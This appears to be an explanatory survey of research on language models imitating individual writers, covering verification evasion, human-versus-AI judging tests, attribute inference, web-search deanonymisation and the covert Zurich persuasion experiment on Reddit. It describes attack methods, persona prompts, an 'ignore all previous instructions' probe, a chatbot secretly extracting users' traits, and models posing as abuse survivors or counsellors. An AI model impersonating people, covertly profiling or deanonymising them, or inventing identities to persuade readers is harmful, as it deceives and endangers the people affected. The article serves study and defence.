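One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the generated review had "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven three-word sequences and the second has eight. They share five of the ten different sequences, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara averaged the highest overlap for each reviewer. The average was above 0.9 for Gemini and 0.33 for the reviewers' own repetition.

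A style is a set of habits that a person brings to new sentences. The invented bus driver from Hull leaves out "I", avoids capitals and writes "half them shops". A model that had learned these habits could use them in a comment about library opening hours. Pasting in "drove a bus down there for 22 years" would not help it write that comment, but verification software may still accept the pasted text because it contains his own grammar and punctuation. Gupta and Ishihara therefore recommend checking for copied text whenever researchers use a similarity score to judge imitation.

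Some repetition is part of a person's style, though. Apart from Gemini, the models mostly reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. This comparison is rough because it set three human reviews against three others, but only one model-written review against three. Similarly, Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets had a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated. Telling a model not to reuse any phrases may therefore stop it from imitating a real habit.

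### Which authors are easier to imitate

For five of the six models, the more alike a reviewer's samples were, the more closely the model imitated them. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok. It was weaker for DeepSeek and not statistically significant.

Part of this pattern may come from how Gupta and Ishihara measured success. If a person's reviews differ greatly, no single text can be close to all of them, and even a genuine new review by that person would score worse. All 100 reviewers were also unusually consistent, so the models would probably do worse with typical reviewers.

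Reviewers with a distinctive style were not clearly easier or harder to imitate than others. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that people who want to disguise their writing should vary their style, because moving towards a more common one may help less.

### Whether imitations get past verification

Zeng and Nini tested whether a person with no special skills could use GPT-4o to fool the methods that forensic linguists use. GPT-4o received samples of a target's writing and rewrote someone else's text in the target's style. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt:

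- a single sentence of instructions
- a prompt that GPT-4o wrote for itself
- a role as an expert mimic, with a checklist of features to copy
- a longer process in which GPT-4o drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best.

Six verification methods rejected nearly all of the imitations, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. Their confidence was highest for tweets and lowest for emails. One method, AdHominem, often gave scores near zero, which are inconclusive. The tweet test used samples of combined tweets totaling about 500 tokens each, so it does not show that the methods could reject a single fake tweet.

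A high rejection rate can also be misleading. On emails, LUAR rejected imitations 69% more often than it rejected real emails by the wrong person. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of those real emails. It was therefore poor at telling Enron employees apart, and may have rejected the imitations mainly because a machine wrote them.

Jemama and Kumar reached the opposite conclusion. They had models continue essays from the first half, and verification software matched 99.9% of the continuations to the essay's author. But the software had learned to recognise shared authorship from pairs of passages from a single essay, which share a topic as well as a writer. A continuation on the same topic could therefore pass without matching the author's style.

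In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) found that an otherwise accurate verification system was vulnerable to more deliberate attacks with language models. Zeng and Nini's results do not contradict this, because they tested only an impersonator who used ordinary prompts, without seeing the verification scores or fine-tuning a model. They note that a more determined attacker could use the scores to keep improving a prompt, or fine-tune a model on the target's writing, but they tested neither method.

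The choice of model also matters. Gupta and Ishihara's simple prompt took no more skill than Zeng and Nini's, yet 29% of Gemini's reviews passed because the model copied so much. Verification therefore looks fairly reliable against someone who pastes a few posts into a chatbot, if there is enough text to test and someone also checks it for copying. It is much less certain to stop an attacker who can tailor an imitation to a particular system.

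## Whether human readers can tell

Unlike verification software, most people reading a comment section have nothing to compare a comment with, so they can only judge whether a human wrote it. Someone who knows the supposed author can also judge whether it sounds like him. The invented comment about the Hull shopping street would probably fool a stranger, but a friend who has heard the bus driver complain about parked cars for years would know it didn't sound like him. Researchers have tested human judges on both questions, with different results.

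### Real Reddit threads next to generated ones

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell a human discussion from a generated one. They took 14 Reddit posts from December 2023, late enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write new comments for each. Each generated thread kept the real thread's usernames, pattern of replies and approximate comment lengths. Judges saw the two threads side by side and picked the one they thought was human.

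The prompt contained style rules but no individual personas. It told the model to express opinions and not to help or reassure anyone, to avoid openly agreeing, to include some typos, to leave out many final full stops and to use emoji rarely.

The 203 judges who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and were right 61% of the time (66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama). Guessing would give 50%. Bouleimen and colleagues note that the overall error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% often treated as the pass mark for a Turing test. That 30% comes from a prediction Turing made about machines in the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, not from his criterion for passing. If passing means that judges do no better than chance, these threads came close but did not pass.

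The statistical model that Bouleimen and colleagues fitted gives these success rates for a typical judge:

| Comments shown | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Thread length made no significant difference overall, and only the eight-comment threads were significantly easier to judge than single comments. The researchers had expected longer threads to be easier because they give judges more chances to notice something odd, but judges may have lost concentration by the sixteenth comment.

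Readers who used Reddit did slightly better. In the 2026 journal version, *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs*, people who used Reddit at least sometimes were right 68% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 59% for people who rarely or never used it. Against Llama, the figures were 58% and 48%. The difference was only just statistically significant.

Bouleimen and colleagues also analysed how the 58 most successful judges explained their choices. About half mentioned formal or polished wording. About a fifth mentioned a lack of typos and slang, and another fifth a lack of personality or too much agreement. The prompt had asked for typos and forbidden open agreement, so the instructions did not fully remove these traits. Some judges also said that the generated comments were longer, although the word counts roughly matched. The researchers suspect that the models put less information into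 the same number of words.

These 58 judges may not have been especially skilled. Each of the 203 participants judged about six pairs, and if all of them had a 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 50 would have done this well by luck. The 58 judges' explanations are a reasonable guide to what people notice, but weaker evidence about which cues help people judge correctly.

### Chatting with a stranger

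Judges who can ask questions should have an advantage over people who only read. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge text a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. In total, 284 students and online workers played 1,023 games.

The researchers tested each of the two main models with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to be a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the model as the human.

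| Model | Basic prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |

The persona doubled how often judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human. When it had only the basic prompt, judges did not pick it significantly more often than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which they picked 23% of the time. Bergen's explanation in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* is that the models can seem human but may not be able to work out how on their own.

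Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Presumably, the model's persona, a shy young person who uses slang, was closer to their idea of a human than the real participants were.

The 73% figure, which Jones and Bergen first reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), is also for an old model, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time they ran a longer test, so they used GPT-5, which is now several versions out of date. The longer test gave 205 new participants 15 minutes per game. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Even with three times as long,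 people could not reliably identify either model.

In the five-minute games, students were harder to fool than online workers. Llama with the persona prompt won 45% of its games against students and 65% against online workers. The university suggests this may be because students could test each other on shared knowledge, such as details of campus life. If so, even a little common ground between the judge and the real person makes it harder for a model to pass as human.

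Most judges made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because training data covers both so heavily. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did. In explaining their choices, judges mentioned writing style and the flow of the conversation more than knowledge, although not knowing something was one of the better signs of a real person.

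### Imitating someone the judge knows

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test whether people can recognise a friend. Three people who know each other join a text chat. One is the judge, one is the target and chats normally, and the third pretends to be the target. The judge sees the other two only as X and Y. For up to ten minutes, all three discuss a problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then the judge guesses whether X or Y is the target. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because asking about last year's birthday present, for example, would immediately reveal who the target is.

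The researchers first ran the game without AI, using ten groups of three. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%). The game is therefore hard even when all the players are human, and a machine can win some rounds without being a perfect copy.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, about 39% of them written by him. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, software searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and combined them with the personal descriptions and the current chat. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the reply for about four cents. The system combined description-based and history-based prompting, with no fine-tuning.

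Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place and a friend pretended to be him, and judges chose the system in 7. In another 20 rounds, the system played against the author, and judges correctly chose the author in 13.

### What 7 out of 10 and 13 out of 20 can show

Both results could easily have come from guessing. Suppose each judge had tossed a coin. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different ways, of which 120 have exactly seven heads, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. The chance of at least seven heads is:

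P(7 or more out of 10) = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

Three heads or fewer is equally likely, so the chance of a result at least this uneven is twice as large, or 0.34. For 13 out of 20, the same calculation gives 0.26. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

Twenty rounds are too few to show that the system was as convincing as the author. The 95% confidence interval for the 13 out of 20 is 43% to 82%, so the judges may have been guessing, or they may have been able to recognise the author four times out of five. Even if his friends could pick him out 65% of the time, a 20-round study would fail to reach statistical significance about three times out of four. Showing that the two were about equally convincing would take many more rounds, with a result that stayed close to 50%.

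Beating a friend's imitation also wouldn't show that the system is as good as the real person, since the friend may be a poor actor. In his own rounds, the author played two games at once, answering each in turn, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The friends' comments are more informative about where the system went wrong. It overdid the author's habits, using too many emoji and opening three messages with "Yo bruh". It also used "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas he usually saves it for the end. When one friend called the players incompetent, the system didn't argue back, though the author would have. The author also mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the judges had been to a bachelor party. The system saw the same conversation but didn't pick up on the reference.

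Some of these faults may come from the prompt, which told the model to stay on topic and may have discouraged it from arguing. The prompt also forbade repeated messages, but this did little to prevent them. When asked directly after the games, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI.

### Friends and strangers as judges

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder for the model by telling judges they might be talking to an AI. Each judge chatted for three minutes with one partner, either a person they knew or a model imitating that person. The study covered 12 imitated people and 114 judges. All the systems in the table could draw on summaries of the person's old messages.

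| Chat partner | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages | 44.4% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on only 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |

Judges accepted the real person 70.5% of the time, so the best model's 44.4% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The three prompted models had a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to copy, but they still tended to sound too polished or too enthusiastic. A small fine-tuned model did much better, although it sometimes changed the subject abruptly. All these models are old, so the results may understate what prompting can now do.

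Even judges who were close friends or siblings of the person struggled if the two rarely texted each other. How often they texted was a significant predictor of accuracy, which makes sense because people who rarely text each other have little idea how the other types.

Asking "Are you AI?" did not expose the models, because they stayed in character. Questions about recent events or the person's current location worked well. Jones and Bergen's judges gained little from asking about the weather, but they were strangers and couldn't check the answers as a friend often can. A model with web search could now answer questions about the news, but it still would not have access to the real person's location.

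Shi and colleagues had no strangers among their judges, but *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both friends and strangers. The researchers built five imitations of a volunteer from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 60 questions, such as whether the volunteer preferred big or small cities, judges ranked the volunteer's real answer and the five imitated answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who knew only basic facts such as the volunteer's education and work.

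The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation, but the strangers significantly preferred the answers of a model that could look up old messages and had no fine-tuning. The friends ranked this method among the worst. On the question about cities, the model's answer favoured big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting "to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town". The volunteer's own answer began "Big cities." A stranger has no reason to reject a balanced answer like the model's, because it could come from almost anyone.

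This is the most direct evidence that strangers are easier to fool than friends, but it covers one volunteer and only 12 judges. The five strangers each made many judgements, so the statistics look impressive, but they don't show that other strangers would agree. The friends' preference for the real answer is easier to trust because it fits the low scores that Shi and colleagues' judges gave prompted models.

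### Why a comment section is easier

Fooling readers online with generated comments is easier than passing most of these tests. Nearly all the readers are strangers, so they can't compare a comment with memories of the author, and an invented user has no friends who could object. The comments are also short. In Bouleimen and colleagues' study, judges who saw one human comment and one generated comment were right about 60% of the time when the model was GPT-4o and no better than chance when it was Llama. The SynthPAI judges also did little better than guessing on single comments.

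Those judges knew that one of the two texts came from a machine, and they could compare it with a real one. Ordinary readers have no such comparison and usually aren't looking for machine-written text. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people tend to believe others are who they say they are, so an imitation that gets past a suspicious judge should be even harder to detect in everyday use.

Most readers also never ask the author any questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compared judges who took part in a conversation to judges who only read the transcript, and the readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. Reading an account's old comments might therefore help less than expected, although the study used conversations, not posting histories. Readers can reply with a question, but Jones and Bergen's results suggest that a model with a good persona prompt could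 pass as human through several minutes of questioning.

Imitating a real account is riskier because its followers may include the owner's friends. They are the most likely to notice a wrong opinion or an overused phrase, and they can ask the owner about it.

A large audience also gives an imitator more chances to get caught. If each reader had only a 1% chance of noticing something wrong, and they noticed independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers did. But it is hard to know whether to believe that reader, because people often accuse real humans too. Shi and colleagues' judges did so in almost 30% of their chats with someone they knew.

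## Inferring a user's profile from their posts

To imitate a stranger's account from a description, someone first has to find out who the stranger is, and few accounts list their owner's age, income or home town. A language model can often work these out from the owner's posts, a task called attribute inference. Suppose the invented bus driver writes:

> someone's dumped a sofa in our tenfoot again. council want forty quid to shift it, that's my electric meter for a fortnight

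He doesn't state his city or his income. But "tenfoot" is a Hull word for the alley behind a row of houses, so he probably lives or grew up there. He pays for electricity in advance and thinks of £40 as two weeks' supply, which suggests that money is tight. That clue is much weaker, since plenty of comfortable people complain about council fees, but weak clues add up over hundreds of comments.

### How often the guesses are right

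Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, carried out the first thorough test of this. They collected 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand. They then gave the comments to nine models, of which GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about being stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

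The scores measure agreement with the researchers' own readings of the comments, which the users never confirmed. The test also covered only attributes that the researchers could infer with reasonable certainty. These made up 1,066 of 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. GPT-4 was therefore very good at inferring what a careful reader could infer, but the comments may have contained no evidence for most of the remaining labels.

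SynthPAI avoids the problem of unconfirmed labels because its users' profiles existed before their comments. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the experiment on it with 18 models. GPT-4 was again the most accurate, at 76% overall.

| Attribute | GPT-4 on real Reddit users | GPT-4 on SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
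| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The models scored about 10 points lower overall on SynthPAI than on real comments, but their ranking stayed the same. Yukhymenko and colleagues think the drop came partly from telling SynthPAI's users not to state facts about themselves outright, which real people sometimes do. GPT-4 also wrote SynthPAI's comments, so it might have been unusually good at spotting its own clues, but Claude 3 Opus, from a different company, did almost as well.

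Removing the obvious details only partly prevents these inferences. Both teams ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which deletes names, places, dates, ages and sums of money. GPT-4 could still infer location about 55% of the time for the real users and about 50% of the time on SynthPAI. For the real users, the tool worked best on the easiest cases, where people had more or less stated the fact. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% in those cases, but only from 69% to 62% in the hardest ones. In the bus driver's comment, the tool would probably delete "forty quid" and leave "tenfoot".

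More recent work uses longer histories and better labels. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in tags next to their usernames. The researchers removed comments that stated the answer directly, which left 93,591. Their system, which organises a user's posts into a network of linked facts, got age right 81% of the time and sex 89%. Giving GPT-4o the whole history worked better, at 92% overall, although seven users' histories were too long for it. On part of SynthPAI, the two methods scored 87% and 89%. These figures are higher than the 76% from 2024, but Khan and colleagues also accepted looser answers, such as the right region instead of the right city.

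They found that the evidence was concentrated in very few posts. Their system typically cited about 3% of a user's history for each inference. Given only those posts, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts from the same user. People could therefore, in principle, protect themselves by editing a handful of comments, but they may not know which ones. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

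A chatbot can also get this information by talking to the user. Staab and colleagues built one that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out its partner's location, age and sex. Its partners were simulated users instructed not to reveal these facts, and it guessed the facts correctly 59% of the time. An account run with a persona prompt could ask the same sort of questions in a comment thread.

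### From a profile to a name

A detailed enough profile can identify someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise gave no answer. Researchers describe such results with two numbers:

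precision = right names / all names given = 226 / 251 = 90%

recall = right names / all users = 226 / 338 = 67%

Each search cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues but might need hours for each person.

They also built a system for searching large collections of accounts. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and software shortlists the 100 accounts whose summaries are most similar to the target's. One model then picks the most likely match, and a stronger one checks it and assigns a confidence level. The system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of given LinkedIn profiles. It found the correct account for 45% of people when the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method, which compared lists of attributes, found 0.1%.

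People who post more are easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films between two artificial accounts and tried to match the two. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A successful match gives an impersonator more of the target's writing to copy, as well as a real name.

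Recall would probably be lower than these figures for people who are trying to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn page evidently don't mind being identified, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a similar test on newer models in October 2026. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, and removed the names. The five best model setups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a provider could not easily block this use. Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

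Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person.

| Defence | Average success of the models |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62% |
| The same, with the text also paraphrased | 46% |
| Revealing details replaced with false ones | 34% |
| Instruction telling the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

The instruction worked best, but an impersonator would leave it out. Replacing details with false ones did not always work, because some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Confusing a model can also harm someone else, because when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it usually named a specific, unrelated person.

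A model may even identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents received anonymised records along with records that contained names. When the task was an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

People who publish a lot may be recognisable from their style. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft and of a college application essay written 15 years earlier. The reasons it gave were often nonsense. The model could not identify Piper's friends who publish little, but it sometimes named other members of their social circle, which suggests it was picking up shared habits. A post on the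 forum LessWrong, *claude knows who you are*, describes a partial repeat in which the same model recognised two other bloggers but failed to recognise one of them from much shorter passages. These informal tests covered only a few prolific writers, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could identify someone whose only public writing is a few hundred comments.

### When the evidence runs out

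The accuracy tests score only attributes that a user's posts reveal. Someone writing a persona prompt may want a complete profile, and a model asked for one tends to add attributes that the posts don't reveal.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that the person is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat that knocked over the coffee. The models then did six tasks that required knowing the person, and another model checked each of the 143,616 resulting claims against the three facts. It accepted claims that were one common-sense step from the evidence and rejected those that relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

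Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims failed this check. For example, the models described the engineer's home as a modern, minimalist apartment. Pure invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. The failure rate also varied by task, from 27% for choosing a birthday present, where a model could use the person's stated hobbies, to 58% for describing their home.

When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and give evidence, the checker found only 1% to 5% of the answers incorrect. The models could therefore be accurate when the task called for it. This suggests that a prompt for writing a profile should ask for a quotation to support every line and allow "unknown" as an answer. Schwager and colleagues' instruction to say when a user was unremarkable has a similar purpose.

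The check tested whether the evidence supported a claim, so a rejected claim could still be true, and the engineer might really have a minimalist apartment. The study also tested assistants that describe or advise a user, and gave them far less information than most posting histories contain, so its percentages may not apply to imitation. But writing a comment in someone's voice seems closer to describing their home than to listing evidence, because the model has to supply an opinion, and often an anecdote, whether or not it has any basis for them.

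Invented details can also become permanent. In a small trial with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. One profile still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier attributes, which encouraged this, but a system that maintains profiles of real accounts could easily have the same rule.

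Even if the model invents nothing, small errors accumulate. If a model got each of eight attributes right 85% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 27% of users (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). An error in the profile can then lead the model to write something the user doesn't believe, such as a complaint about a car ban in the voice of a bus driver who has spent years asking for one. If someone posts that comment under his name or a similar one, readers will attribute the view to him. Wen and Li face a similar problem because their generated interviews attribute made-up statements to real people. They warn against treating the answers as evidence of what those people think, and they do not release the transcripts.

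### Consent and inferred data

People who post in public accept that strangers will read their comments, but they have not agreed to let someone combine ten years of those comments into a profile, link it to their name or use it to write new comments in their voice. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users have relied on such work being too expensive to do to ordinary people, and that this protection has gone. On Hacker News and Reddit, they tested only users whose identities or account links they already knew, but they also ran their agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They judged that it named 9 of the scientists correctly, though they could not be certain. To limit misuse, they did not publish the agent or its exact prompts.

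An imitation also uses other people's writing. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated their lead author with an archive of his private conversations, which included roughly 265,000 messages from other people. The researchers replaced the senders' names with codes, deleted the key and destroyed the processed messages after the study. A facilitator watched every game in case the system revealed something about a third party, which it never did. These are sensible precautions, but Wen and Li's results suggest that someone who obtained the archive could still have identified senders without their names. Commercial assistants can now connect to people's private messages, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that the strongest public objection to one such product was made on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed. History-based prompting with public posts raises a milder form of the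 same problem, because the examples usually include the comments that the target was answering.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues argue that all eight attributes in their study meet this definition, because someone could combine them with other information to identify the user. The definition has no exception for information that is public or that the person never stated. A model's guess that the bus driver is short of money would therefore count as personal data if he can be identified. A false detail would plausibly count too, since it still relates to him. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives extra protection to political opinions, which a profile written for imitation will often include. Such a profile can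 still be legal, because the GDPR allows several grounds for using personal data besides consent, but the fact that the posts were public is not sufficient by itself.

### Invented people as a substitute

Synthetic profiles avoid many of these problems. Staab and colleagues could not responsibly publish their Reddit data, so other researchers could not check their results or test defences on the same comments. Yukhymenko and colleagues could publish all of SynthPAI because its users do not exist. SynthPAI seems to be a good replacement for studying attribute inference, since the models ranked in the same order as on the Reddit data and the anonymiser failed in the same way.

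The dataset is less useful for studying imitation, because the users in it have no real comments to compare an imitation with. It also covers only forum threads. Yukhymenko and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to train a better profiling model, but they expect the benefit to research on defences to outweigh that risk.

Synthetic text is not automatically private, either. A model wrote all of Wen and Li's interviews, yet other models could identify about half of the people they were based on, because the facts came from real lives. A persona prompt based on a real account can be identifiable for the same reason, even with the name changed. Synthetic profiles protect privacy only if the person is also invented, and they don't protect people whose posts someone has already collected.

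## The Reddit field experiment and the evidence on persuasion

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with people on Reddit. Their software guessed some posters' traits from their old posts, as in the studies above, and wrote many of its replies in the voices of invented people. The researchers wanted to know whether such comments change minds on a real forum. The university later issued a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action.

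### How the experiment worked

The forum was r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment convinces the poster to reconsider, they award it a delta (Δ).

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft that the researchers later withdrew, describes the method. Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack, and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the writing models could use these inferences. In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after being fine-tuned on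 comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

The generic and personalised replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The system produced 16 candidate replies for every post, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content. The winning reply was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

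The researchers told the forum they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The archive that the moderators later released contains comments from 33 accounts.

### Invented survivors and counsellors

In a document of planned prompts, the researchers told the model not to lie about facts and real events, but said it was "allowed to make up a persona" and describe its past experiences. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Unlike SynthPAI's agents, which each had a fixed profile, a model with this permission could invent any personal history that suited the argument.

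Some of these invented identities were very sensitive. One account, in a thread about sexual violence against men, claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints all three comments. The moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse. In a comment that Willison quotes, the supposed author describes a Hispanic wife whose relatives came from El Salvador, never vote Republican and mostly want strict immigration control. That comment had presumably passed the researchers' check.

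Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators released and measure how common such claims were. In 43% of the comments, the writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity. About 65% of the comments drew authority from personal experience, and only 4% from formal credentials.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46% of comments referred to the reader's identity. This figure probably overstates how much the comments were tailored, because their examples of such references include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which need not describe the person being answered. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalised condition, but nobody can confirm this from the archive, because it does not show which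 condition each comment belonged to.

### How 137 deltas became "three to six times"

According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas:

137 / 1,783 = 7.7%

The draft has higher rates, because the researchers calculated them from a smaller set of comments.

| Comments by | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
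| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Models, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The three rates for the models cover 478 posts. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted. They don't report how many posts were in each condition, but judging by the confidence intervals, each probably had about 160. If so, comments on the 478 posts received about 70 deltas, or 15%. The other 1,300 or so comments would have received about 67, or 5%.

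The released archive covers 1,515 threads in five forums, which exceeds the number of posts in the draft. Some of the 1,783 comments may therefore not have been part of the experiment the draft reports.

Dropping deleted posts is reasonable, since someone who deletes a post after ten minutes has little chance to award a delta, but it also excludes posts that people deleted because the replies annoyed them. The researchers do not explain whether they treated the human comments in the same way. In a rough worst case, where none of the 583 dropped posts earned a delta, the models' rate would be 70/1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

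The human rate, 2.7%, uses yet another denominator. It covers only root-level comments, which reply directly to the post, and counts a comment as successful if a delta appears anywhere in the discussion below it. The claim of "three to six times" comes from dividing the models' three rates by 2.7%, which gives 6.7, 6.2 and 3.3. Dividing the 7.7% figure by 2.7% gives 2.8, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the 7.7% figure covers every comment the accounts made, regardless of what it replied to or whether the post stayed up.

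### What the comparison can show

Participants in most persuasion experiments are paid and know they are being studied. The posters in the Zurich experiment were unpaid and did not know, and they were defending opinions they had volunteered on subjects they had chosen. The researchers report in the draft that no user raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. This fits the evidence that strangers are bad at recognising a single comment as AI-written, although anyone who was suspicious may have moved on without saying so.

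But the random assignment only makes the three model conditions comparable with one another. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to models or people, so the human rate comes from users who chose which posts to reply to. Each model reply was also the best of 16 drafts, an advantage few human commenters have. The researchers checked whether the models did better because they replied quickly, and the results held up when they accounted for timing.

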